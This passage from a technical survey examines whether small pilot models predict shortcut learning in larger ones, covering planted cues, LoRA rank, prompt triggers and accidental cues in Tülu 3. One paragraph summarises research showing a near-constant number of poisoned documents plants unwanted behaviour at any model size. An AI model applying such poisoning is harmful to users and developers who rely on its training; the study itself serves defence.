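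Suppose a developer trains one pilot model, which gets 16% of the word-overlap pairs right, and one full-size model, which gets 40% right. If each score has a standard deviation of 12 points across seeds, the developer can't tell whether size or the seed reduced reliance on the shortcut. The difference between two scores would have a standard deviation of $12\sqrt{2}$, or about 17 points, so two models of the same size would differ by at least 24 points about one time in six.

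If the true difference between two model sizes were 12 points, a developer would need about 16 runs of each size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A developer may be able to afford that many pilot runs, but normally not that many full runs. Even if the pilots gave the exact average for the larger size, the one full run could still be 20 points above or below it.

These calculations assume that the spread is the same at both sizes, which may be wrong. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. These figures are for ordinary errors, and the spread in reliance on a shortcut might not vary with model size in the same way.

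A pilot with a very small model can also make the random seed look unimportant. In *Generalization in NLI*, repeated runs of BERT-tiny had almost identical HANS scores because every run relied almost entirely on the shortcut. The seed can only visibly affect the scores once some runs start to learn an alternative to the shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that many solutions fit MNLI equally well and that chance determines which one a training run reaches. Later work on the same 100 models supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that models with high and low scores on the word-overlap pairs lie in separate basins. Gradually changing one model's parameters into another's keeps the loss low if both models are in the same basin, but passes through worse models if they are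 not. A run that has learned to rely on word overlap may therefore be unlikely to move to the better solution.

### Cues planted in fine-tuning data

Nobody controlled how well word overlap predicted the answers in MNLI. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted their own cues to control how well they predicted the answers. In one experiment, they added the word "honestly" to Yelp reviews. One-star reviews in the training data never contained it, two-star reviews contained it 25% of the time, and so on up to 100% for five stars. The conflict test reversed these percentages.

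Other planted cues were subtler. In some datasets, a language model rewrote the reviews so that high ratings went with a formal style and low ratings with a casual one, or high ratings with Shakespeare's style and low ratings with Hemingway's. For beer reviews, the task was to predict the palate rating. In one version, the cue was the presence of an added passage about aroma. In the other, it was the opinion of the aroma in that passage, which matched the reviewer's opinion of the palate.

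The table shows how many percentage points each model's macro F1, a score averaged over the classes, fell from the ordinary test to the conflict test. BERT has 110 million parameters, and the Llama models come from Meta.

| Planted cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: "honestly" | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Yelp: any of 15 synonyms | 20.3 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
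| Yelp: a country or a city | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Yelp: formal or casual style | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Yelp: Shakespeare or Hemingway | 33.4 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 8.4 |
| Beer: passage about aroma | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Beer: opinion of aroma | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

Zhou and colleagues also planted the five Yelp cues in Go Emotions, a dataset of short texts labelled by emotion. Across all 12 combinations of cue and dataset, BERT's performance dropped more than the Llama models' did in 33 of 36 comparisons. A pilot with BERT would therefore have found cues that the Llama models also use, but would usually have overestimated the drop in their performance. Size is only one possible reason for the difference, because the researchers trained all of BERT's parameters but only a small set of added parameters for the Llama models.

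Llama 2 7B and 13B make a better pair for comparing sizes because they belong to the same family and had the same kind of fine-tuning. The 13B model had the larger drop in 9 of the 12 cases, including both style cues on Yelp. Its 56.2-point drop for "honestly" is probably a fluke. The published variance for that entry is a division error, which suggests a single run, and the drop was only 2.5 points when the cue was slightly weaker. The style results are more reliable, but they don't establish a general trend.

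Llama 3 8B, which is newer than Llama 2 7B and had more and better pretraining data, resisted some cues better but did worse when the cue was an author's style or an opinion of the beer's aroma. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better pretraining may help a model detect subtle features, including misleading ones. The aroma result fits this, because a model has to interpret the opinion in the added passage to use it as a shortcut. The result for formal style is less certain, because Llama 3 8B lost 25.1 points of macro F1 but only 8.6 points of accuracy.

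Slightly weaker correlations often caused much smaller drops. When Zhou and colleagues multiplied the percentages for "honestly" by 0.8, so that 80% of five-star reviews contained the word, BERT's drop on Yelp fell from 31.0 points to 8.1. The same change reduced Llama 3 8B's drop for the opinion of aroma from 22.6 points to 0.2. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit of a correction by weakening the correlation rather than removing it. But the drop for author's style in Go Emotions remained large, at 21.2 points for Llama 2 7B with the weaker correlation.

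### How many parameters fine-tuning changes

A developer can also vary how much of a model fine-tuning changes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and widely used method, freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

The adapter's rank, $r$, is the number of columns in matrix $B$ and the number of rows in matrix $A$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, rank 1 means training 2,000 numbers and rank 64 means training 128,000.

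In the Brown University thesis *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) studied how rank affects reliance on planted tokens by inserting dates, country names or HTML tags into the training examples of one class. A single date per example could be enough to control a model. One model was trained at rank 64 with a date in every example of one class. When all 25,000 test examples contained a date, the model assigned 98.7% of them to that class. The figure was 98.0% when the dates were in the other class's training examples instead.

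Most of the thesis instead measures how much accuracy rises when the test examples contain tokens that point to the right class. The table shows this gain for a 335-million-parameter model on IMDB film reviews. Half of one class's reviews contained the tokens, so the largest possible gain was 25 points, for a model that got all of those reviews right with the tokens and wrong without them.

| Inserted in each chosen review | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
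|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country name | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| One HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| One date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Country names, 10% of the review's length | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| HTML tags, 10% of the review's length | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| Dates, 10% of the review's length | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

A higher rank increased reliance on a single country name or HTML tag, but reduced reliance on a single date or on many tokens.

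Mateos Salles explains the reversal by the number of directions each feature needs in the model's internal representation. The shortcut needs only one, which even a rank-1 adapter can provide, while the task needs several. On this account, a few tokens are enough for the shortcut to keep the training loss low, so extra rank strengthens the shortcut. When tokens are abundant, the shortcut no longer explains all the data, and the model uses the extra rank for the task. But half of the class's reviews had no tokens in either condition, so the shortcut left the same number of reviews unexplained in both.

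How easily an adapter can detect the cue may explain the pattern better. One country name in a long film review is a faint signal, and a rank-1 adapter barely learns it. When cue tokens make up a tenth of the text, an adapter of any rank learns them, so extra rank mainly helps with the intended task. The rank-1 adapter already detected single dates easily, which would explain why they behave like the abundant tokens. If this is right, a pilot with a low-rank adapter would understate reliance on faint cues and overstate reliance on obvious ones.

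Larger models gained less from the tokens on IMDB. With dense tokens and rank 64, the gain was 6.97 points for a 22-million-parameter model and 0.85 for Llama 3 8B. This comparison overstates the larger model's resistance to the tokens, because it makes fewer mistakes for them to correct. A model that already classifies 95% of each class correctly can gain at most 1.25 points in this test. In a separate experiment, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters gained 12.3 points, about half of the maximum possible, so size alone did not make models immune.

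### Cues planted in the prompt

A language model can also learn a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. The model labels a new example by continuing the text. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted cues in the labelled examples. Most of their tasks were to classify reviews as positive or negative, and a typical prompt contained four examples. They attached a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the examples with one label, and then to test texts with the other label.

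They tested two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and four sizes of OPT, a model family from Meta. The averages below cover four datasets for OPT and three for GPT-2, because both GPT-2 models gave the same answer to every example in the fourth.

| Model | Accuracy without triggers, % | Drop with word, points | Drop with sentence, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 51.1 | 1.0 | 18.3 |
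| GPT-2 large | 62.3 | 33.7 | 50.2 |
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT-13B | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Two control experiments support the conclusion that the models had learned the trigger from the prompt. Adding triggers to the prompt alone, or to the test text alone, changed accuracy by only a few points.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts in prompts, which is an example of inverse scaling, where a measured behaviour gets worse as models grow. The evidence is mixed. Among the OPT models, the drop for the word hardly changes up to 6.7 billion parameters and then doubles at 13 billion, so the trend depends on one model. The drop for the sentence increases by only about three points across the whole range, and on a dataset of product reviews OPT-13B had the smallest drop of the four.

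The comparison between the two GPT-2 models has a different problem. GPT-2 base was close to guessing even without triggers, so it had little accuracy to lose. A pilot on GPT-2 base would still have been badly misleading about how the word trigger affects GPT-2 large. On one set of film reviews, that trigger lowered GPT-2 large's accuracy by 51 points and GPT-2 base's by almost nothing.

The trend also reverses in extraction tasks. Tang and colleagues asked the models to extract a detail from a text, such as the name of a film's director. They put trigger signs or words around the director's name in the prompt, but around an actor's name in the test text. OPT-13B had a smaller drop than OPT-1.3B with both kinds of trigger on both datasets. Tang and colleagues nevertheless describe inverse scaling in both classification and extraction.

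### Why better learning can mean more shortcuts

If a prompt contains two positive reviews that end in "This is a shortcut." and two negative reviews that don't, two rules fit all four labels. A model could judge the reviewer's opinion or look for the added sentence. A model that is better at finding patterns is more likely to notice the added sentence, but that skill doesn't help it determine which rule the user meant. A weaker model might ignore the sentence along with everything else in the examples.

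Pretraining can favour the intended rule. The words "positive" and "negative" suggest a judgement of opinion, and a model that can already make that judgement may be more likely to use it. This may be why OPT-1.3B had smaller drops than GPT-2 large, despite being larger. GPT-2 large could pick up the trigger but was poor at judging reviews. If so, reliance on the cue can rise as a model gets better at learning from examples and fall as it gets better at the task, so there is no reason to expect the same trend for every cue.

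Following the trigger is sometimes correct, such as when a user marks urgent messages with a symbol and wants the model to sort messages by it. Training a model to ignore such patterns would make it worse at learning new rules from a prompt.

Tang and colleagues found that performance dropped more when one of the eight examples in a prompt contained a trigger than when four did. They see this as a sign that models readily detect shortcuts. But if models simply learned the trigger from the examples, more triggers should have strengthened the effect. Something else may be involved, such as the triggers' position in the prompt, since the researchers also found that triggers near the end had the most influence.

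Later studies give only partial support. Zhou and colleagues argue that inserted words are too obvious to mislead advanced models, but in their own experiments "honestly" lowered Llama 2 7B's score on Go Emotions by 32 points. That model had been fine-tuned, so the result does not show whether inserted words mislead models that are only prompted. Mateos Salles tested prompts with Phi-3.5-vision, which takes both images and text. The example images had a patch that matched their class, and their captions had a matching token. Adding the patch to the test image usually lowered accuracy instead of raising it, so the model had apparently not learned to use the patch as a shortcut.

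Tang and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters and dates from 2022, so their results are weak evidence about much larger or newer models. A developer can test for a suspected cue by adding it to or removing it from the finished model's prompt and comparing the answers, which requires neither a small pilot nor retraining.

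## Language models of several sizes trained on the same data

In the experiments with planted cues, the model had one classification task and the researchers knew which cue to test. The data used to train a language model as an assistant teach it many behaviours at once, from writing code to refusing dangerous requests, and nobody has a list of the accidental correlations in them. One published study tests whether models of different sizes learn the same accidental correlations from the same data. Several others test whether the training data that work better for small models also work better for large ones. Such a match is useful to developers, but it is weak evidence that the models learn the same shortcuts.

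### Accidental cues in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is a family of assistants that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024, *Tülu 3*) released versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters along with the training data, so outsiders can trace an odd behaviour to its source. All three versions use the same set of about 940,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

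In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental cues in these data. They argue that developers assemble such data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that a model can learn to recognise the chunk instead of the situation that calls for the behaviour. For example, "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the Tülu 3 data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes responds to formally worded questions with code that nobody asked for.

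Their search for cues starts from a description of an unwanted behaviour, such as writing unnecessary code, so a developer doesn't need to suspect a cue in advance. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five attributes taken from the training data, the model under test answers them, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the behaviour. Attributes from the highest-scoring prompts are then more likely to appear in the next round. To find the source of a failure, the researchers retrieve the 1,000 training answers that most closely match the unwanted behaviour and count the features that recur in the corresponding prompts. For the unwanted code, formal and elaborate vocabulary had a count of 831.

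### Adding the trigger and counting the change

The search finds failures but does not measure how much a cue contributes to them. For that, Murray and colleagues take ordinary prompts, add the suspected trigger and count how often the behaviour occurs with and without it:

$$\text{effect} = \Pr(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{trigger added}) - \Pr(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{trigger absent}).$$

For example, Tülu 3 tends to give very short answers in Malay. The researchers translated short English questions, such as how many planets are in the solar system, into Malay. In English the model gave the number and named all eight planets, but in Malay it gave only the number. If, to use invented figures, 75% of the Malay answers and 15% of the English ones were short, the effect would be 60 percentage points.

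This measures reliance if only the trigger changes, but translation may change more than that. A model that knows Malay poorly might give short answers for that reason, whatever its fine-tuning data contained, and the small model probably knows Malay less well. A good control would be a model that was not trained on that data.

Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction examples, which usually ask for a one-word answer. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. The control, a model from another developer called Qwen2-7B, was nearly unaffected.

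They also changed the training data. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that accompanies 93% of such problems in its data. Models trained without the phrase never used it, and when the researchers mixed problems with and without it, its frequency in the model's answers varied with the mixture. This is good evidence that the model learned the correlation during fine-tuning, but the researchers did not compare model sizes in this experiment.

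### Three cues at three sizes

For the size comparison, Murray and colleagues measured three cues in the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

| Trigger in the prompt | Behaviour the data link to it |
|---|---|
| Malay or Indonesian | Very short answers |
| The words "Write a Python function" | Code with no introductory sentence |
| A character's backstory in a maths problem | A particular format for the solution |

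All the models learned all three correlations to a significant degree. The 8B model followed them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. Murray and colleagues conclude that scaling does not greatly affect whether a model learns such features, and that the result supports using the 8B model as a testbed. If they are right, developers could save a great deal of money, because the 8B model has about one-fiftieth of the parameters of the 405B model and fine-tuning it on the same examples takes roughly 2% of the computing power.

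Three cues are a small sample. If only half of all accidental cues carried over from the small model to the large ones, all three tested would still do so about one time in eight. At the 95% confidence level, the result rules out only carry-over rates below about 37%, and only if the cues are a random sample.

The cues are probably not representative of what models of every size learn, because the researchers chose them using the 8B model and then checked that they also appeared in larger models. This check could reveal that a cue was missing from the larger models, but it could not find a cue that only the 405B model had learned. The selection might also explain why the smallest model looked the most consistent. If the researchers picked cues with a strong effect in the 8B model, those cues would tend to look weaker in any other model, including a second 8B model trained with a different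 seed.

It is also hard to generalise from these cues to shortcuts like grass or word overlap. A larger BERT could stop relying on word overlap because working out what the sentences meant was a better rule. When a dataset links backstories to a solution format, there may be no better rule for a larger model to learn for choosing the format. Murray and colleagues distinguish their cases from classical shortcut learning, in which the right feature is usually well defined. Assistant data demonstrate a behaviour but rarely specify all the situations in which it is appropriate.

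Another finding by Murray and colleagues would make a better test of whether larger models rely less on shortcuts. About 250 examples in the Tülu 3 data ask when somebody invented a thing that they did not invent, and the answer corrects the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The truth of the claim is a core feature here, and a larger model presumably knows more of the facts, so it might rely less on the wording. The size comparison does not include this cue, but Murray and colleagues did test two changes to the training data. Either removing the false claims or adding true ones made the model reject fewer true claims, and it still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

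A model may reject a correct sum even when it can produce the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, responds to "Is 5+8=13?" by saying that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 13. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes the same kind of mistake, though less consistently.

In the same family, the search for unwarranted refusals succeeded on all 75 final prompts for both Haiku and Sonnet, but on only 1% for Opus 4.5, the largest of the three. Unwanted code was about as common for Opus (32%) as for Haiku (28%). These figures can't isolate the effect of size, because Anthropic has not published the training data and the search adapts its prompts to each model. They do suggest that one family can have different trends for different behaviours, and testing three cues in Tülu 3 could easily miss this.

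A pilot that stops after supervised fine-tuning may also give a wrong estimate of a cue's final strength. Tülu 3 is trained further on pairs of better and worse answers, and with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In the 8B model, these two stages strengthened some cues and weakened others, and Murray and colleagues found no simple way to predict which. The cues generally survived, so the model from supervised fine-tuning was enough to identify them.

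### Losses across ten training datasets

Testing cues one at a time is slow and covers only the cues that someone has found. A broader approach is to change the training data and check whether small and large models respond the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, books or scientific articles. The other four contained web text chosen by selection algorithms, one of which picked the examples expected to do the most harm.

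The researchers measured each model's loss, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to the correct text, on six test sets. On a given test set, each of the ten training datasets produces a pair of losses, one from the small model and one from the large model. If the ten pairs lie close to a line, a developer can use the small model to predict which data will help or harm the large one.

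The losses of a 57-million-parameter model closely tracked those of the 760-million-parameter model, even though the small model used 175 times less computing power. It used less because it had about 13 times fewer parameters and was trained on about 13 times less text. The smallest model had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less computing power than the large one. Its losses tracked the large model's well on four test sets but not on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering.

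These figures are less exact than they look. An appendix lists the small model in the main comparison as having 80 million parameters and using 85 times less computing power than the large one. It also describes the correlation as very strong when computing power differs by a factor of 370, though slightly weaker on tests such as SQuAD. Both accounts support the general finding but leave some doubt about where small models stop being useful.

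The training datasets were also extremely different. A model trained on Markdown files will predict ordinary web text badly at any size, and a few contrasts like that can produce a high correlation among ten points. A developer normally compares recipes that are much more alike, and has to use the small model's results to tell apart subtler differences.

### Small models that perform no better than chance

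On HellaSwag and COPA, two multiple-choice tests, Khaddaj and colleagues found that some small models scored no better than random guessing, but their losses still correlated highly with those of the large model.

A change in the data can lower a small model's loss without changing its accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first. For example, if the change raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 15% while a wrong answer stays at 30%, the model still gets the question wrong, but its loss on the correct answer falls from 2.30 to 1.90. The same change could raise the accuracy of a larger model that already gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities.

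In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for probabilities when using small models to choose between training datasets. On two tests of programming ability, the small models' accuracy was almost useless for predicting which dataset would be better for a large model, but the probability they gave to the correct answer predicted this about 80% of the time. Using probability instead of accuracy did not help on two maths tests.

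This suggests recording probabilities as well as answers in conflict tests for shortcuts. Larger BERT models relied less on word overlap, but this could not have been predicted from the smallest models' HANS scores. The small models' probabilities might have shown the beginning of the change, although neither study tested that.

### Which training images matter

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested whether small image classifiers can identify the training images that influence a large one. Their method gives every training image $i$ a weight $\tau(z)_i$ for its effect on a particular test image $z$. The predicted loss on that image after training on a subset $D$ of the data is the sum of the weights:

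$$\hat f_z(D) = \sum_{i\in D}\tau(z)_i.$$

The researchers then train networks on random subsets of the data and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A correlation of 1 means that the weights correctly predict the order of the subsets by loss, and 0 means that they don't predict it at all.

On ImageNet, weights computed from the large network scored 0.21, and weights computed from smaller networks, including some about 1,000 times smaller, scored at least 0.19. The most helpful and most harmful training images for a given test image also overlapped considerably between network sizes and often had similar visual attributes.

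The small networks therefore did the task nearly as well as the large one, which did it badly. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low scores to limitations of current methods and to randomness in training. They caution that a better method might reveal a different trade-off between size and accuracy.

Two networks can also share the same influential training images but use different features of them. For a test photograph of a cow on grass, the most influential images for both networks might be of other cows on grass, but one network could be using the grass and the other the shape of the cow. A researcher could test this by checking whether images of other animals on grass also influence both networks' predictions.

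Khaddaj and colleagues also used such weights to select pretraining text for the 760-million-parameter language model. Text selected with smaller models was always much better than a random selection, but the benefit started to shrink when the large model used four times as much computing power as the small one. Average losses still agreed when the difference was 175 times.

### Why correlated losses can hide different shortcuts

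Two models can respond in exactly the same way to changes in their training data and still use different features. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a pilot model and a full-size model on three datasets with different amounts of garbled text.

| Recipe | Pilot's loss | Full run's loss | Pilot's accuracy on conflict examples | Full run's accuracy on conflict examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
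| Much garbled text | 3.2 | 2.4 | 20% | 70% |
| Some garbled text | 3.0 | 2.2 | 20% | 70% |
| No garbled text | 2.8 | 2.0 | 20% | 70% |

The two models' losses are perfectly correlated across the three recipes because garbled text harms both models equally. But the pilot model follows the shortcut on most conflict examples, while the full-size model usually does not. The correlation reflects how the models respond to differences between the recipes. Since all three recipes contain the same shortcut, the losses don't show how much either model relies on it.

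Conversely, two models may share a shortcut but have weakly correlated losses because the recipes differ in something that only the larger model can learn. For instance, if some recipes contain more rare facts, the larger model might improve on a trivia test while the smaller one does not. This may partly explain why the smallest model in the experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues did badly on TriviaQA.

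Averaging the loss over a test set makes a shortcut even harder to detect. If conflict examples make up 1% of the test set and a recipe raises the loss on them by 1, the average loss rises by only 0.01. Wang and colleagues report that using a poorly configured small model to choose a dataset can raise a large model's loss by more than 0.25. Differences of that size between recipes would hide the effect of the conflict examples.

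Khaddaj and colleagues looked at individual test examples and found that agreement varied much more than the averages suggest. The two models' losses correlated highly on the great majority of HellaSwag examples, but less well on SQuAD examples. The average correlation can therefore be high even when the small model's loss is a poor predictor of the large model's loss on many examples.

This design could still be adapted to shortcuts. A researcher would build training datasets in which a cue is right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, train both sizes of model on each, and test them on conflict examples. A strong correlation between the two models' results would show that making the cue more predictive affects both similarly. The researcher would also have to compare the losses or accuracies themselves, because correlation ignores a constant difference between the models.

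### Choosing a dataset with a small model

A developer who corrects a shortcut usually has to choose between several versions of the data, and a pilot may help with that choice even if it measures reliance on the shortcut poorly. In the largest public test of such choices, Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 text datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. They then measured how often results from small models correctly predicted which of two datasets was better for the largest model.

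The ranking from models with 150 million parameters was right for about 80% of pairs of datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so the ranking would have been wrong for about 60 of them.

Very small models could predict which training dataset would give better results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but predictions for HellaSwag required much more computing power. Results on BoolQ were nearly unpredictable until the researchers used partly trained versions of the largest model.

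Magnusson and colleagues explain part of this variation by comparing how much scores differ between datasets with how much they change when only the random seed changes. A small model ranks the datasets reliably when the differences between them are large relative to this seed noise. By that standard, it would be difficult to rank datasets by how much they lead models to rely on word overlap, since that reliance varied so much between BERT runs of the same size.

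They also tried eight ways of extrapolating from a curve fitted to results at several small sizes. With noisy measurements, none gave better choices for the same computing power than ranking the datasets at a single size. Extrapolation should in principle help, because ranking at one size can't predict that a dataset which starts behind will later overtake another. Noise may well cause the same problem for a developer who extrapolates reliance on a shortcut from a few pilots.

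Magnusson and colleagues released the models, including more than 30,000 intermediate versions. Other researchers could run conflict tests on them without training anything and check whether a dataset that increases reliance on a cue at 150 million parameters also does so at 1 billion.

### How the learning rate changes the verdict

Wang and colleagues object that DataDecide uses the same training settings for every dataset at a given size. Developers of large models tune the settings to the dataset they have chosen, so a dataset that does worse than another under fixed settings could do better than it after tuning. In their experiments, they tuned the large model separately for each dataset. When small models were trained at standard learning rates, their results ranked the datasets with a correlation below 0.75 to the large model's ranking. Very low learning rates gave much better rankings.

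They explain the difference with an approximation for a single training step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\ell$ the training loss and $\ell_{\text{val}}$ the loss on validation data, the step changes the validation loss by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell^{\top}H\,\nabla\ell,$$

where $H$ describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term is large when a step that helps on the training data also helps on the validation data. The second term is a penalty for taking too large a step, and it grows with the square of the learning rate.

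Suppose the dot product in the first term is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.9 for dataset B, and the curvature product in the second term is 10 for A and 4 for B. With the same model, A looks better at a learning rate of 0.01, where it reduces the loss by 0.0095 and B reduces it by 0.0088. B looks better at a learning rate of 0.1, where it reduces the loss by 0.07 and A reduces it by 0.05.

A lower learning rate helps rank datasets but may be a poor choice for finding shortcuts. At a very low rate, the ranking depends mostly on how well the training data match the validation data, so a dataset that shares a shortcut with the validation data counts as a good match. Wang and colleagues recommend learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual, and a model trained that slowly may also learn little beyond the most available features. By this reasoning, which their experiments did not test, a developer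 would need one pilot with a low learning rate to compare datasets and another with the full run's recipe to look for shortcuts.

### Cues that appear in very few documents

Pilot pretraining runs usually use less text than the full run, so they include fewer examples of any rare cue. This matters if learning a cue depends on the number of times it appears rather than its share of the data. Experiments on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to teach a model an unwanted behaviour, provide some evidence about which it depends on.

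In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough for the attack to work at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents' share of the data therefore had little effect. Anthropic, which took part in the work, cautions that this may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

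Tülu 3 contains an accidental case that looks similar. About 0.02% of its fine-tuning prompts (220 of roughly 940,000) teach the model who made it. Murray and colleagues found that this was enough for Tülu 3 to sometimes claim that Ai2 had also made other companies' models.

If learning a cue depends on the number of examples that contain it, a pilot trained on a random sample of the data can miss a cue that the full run will learn. Khaddaj and colleagues' 57-million-parameter model was trained on about a thirteenth as much text as their 760-million-parameter one. If 400 documents in a full dataset contained the cue, a pilot with that fraction of the data would include only about 30 of them, although the cue's share of the data would be the same in both runs.

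Developers can usually avoid this problem in fine-tuning, because the dataset is small enough to train the pilot on all of it. The three Tülu 3 models were trained on the same examples during supervised fine-tuning, which may be one reason their cues carried over. For pretraining, a developer could keep every document from small or unusual sources in the pilot's data and sample only from the large ones. The pilot's data would then overrepresent the small or unusual sources, but the pilot would be less likely to miss their cues.

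The poisoning result does not apply to every rare feature. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, only larger models learned the rarest numerical tasks. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) also reports thresholds in model size and in the share of the data devoted to knowledge, and finds that the threshold frequency follows a power law in model size. Models of any size may need about the same number of examples to learn a simple association between a distinctive cue and a behaviour, while harder material also requires a larger model.

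An attacker can also choose a cue that nothing else in the data contradicts. Most ordinary shortcuts have exceptions, such as cows on beaches, so the balance between examples and exceptions matters too. When Murray and colleagues added maths problems without the phrase "I hope it is correct", the model used the phrase less often, even when the number of examples containing it stayed the same. A random sample preserves that balance, so a pilot model trained on one is better suited to common cues with exceptions than to rare cues without them.

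## Short training runs compared with long ones

A developer can also save computing power by training a full-size network for only a short time. The developer can either interrupt a full run early or plan a short one from the outset. These can produce different networks even after the same number of steps, because developers usually raise the learning rate at the start of a run and lower it towards the end. A run planned for 1,000 steps goes through that whole schedule, while a 100,000-step run interrupted at step 1,000 may still be near the beginning of it.

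A planned short run is a better pilot than an interrupted long run because it ends with a finished model, as the full run will. But much of the research on the order in which networks learn features uses interrupted runs, since one long run can yield dozens of snapshots. The two kinds of run are the same if the learning rate never changes.

### Why simple features tend to come first

Training changes each weight according to how much a small change would immediately reduce the loss. A feature that predicts the label by itself can therefore reduce the loss from the first step, while one that combines several inputs helps little until the network has begun to combine them.

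*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* analyzes a task in which a simple shortcut competes with a more complex core feature. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, meaning it is $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they are equal. Neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except on a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, called the conflict examples. The other numbers are noise.

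Let $w_s$ be a neuron's weight on the shortcut and $w_c$ the strength of its weights in the direction that XOR requires. The starting weights have size $\theta$ and the learning rate is $\eta$. In a very brief opening phase, each neuron's shortcut weight takes the sign that makes it useful. After that, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, each step increases the two strengths by

$$\Delta |w_s| \approx \eta\,(|w_s| + \theta), \qquad \Delta |w_c| \lesssim \eta\left(|w_c| + \frac{\theta}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

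Both can grow exponentially, but the fixed part of the shortcut's growth is about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large, or 100 times for inputs of $d = 10{,}000$ numbers. The shortcut therefore dominates early in training mainly because this fixed part puts it far ahead at the start. After a number of steps proportional to $\log\log(d)/\eta$, the network's answer to a typical input is the third number.

### When the shortcut suppresses the core feature

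For the rest of the training period that the theorem covers, the shortcut slows learning of the core feature. As in the parity task, most examples soon produce little gradient, so the XOR weights hardly grow. After roughly $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on conflict examples. Without the shortcut, the same amount of training would be enough to learn XOR.

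The theorem applies to a two-layer ReLU network with small starting weights and a constant learning rate. Every step uses a large batch of fresh examples, so the network can't memorise the exceptions. The proof also requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so conflict examples must become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. The theorem doesn't cover what happens if training continues.

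If conflict examples keep a fixed share of the data, the network may eventually learn XOR. The evidence for this comes from simulations and an idealised calculation. The shortcut's weights stop growing when the two groups of examples balance, as in the one-layer parity networks. At that point the network's confidence in the shortcut's answer, expressed as log-odds, is

$$\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

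The conflict examples still supply a gradient for the core feature. For a single neuron that starts at this balance with a core feature of strength $w_0$, the calculation gives the number of steps until the core feature overtakes the shortcut:

$$t^* = \frac{\log\left(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0\right)}{2\eta\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}.$$

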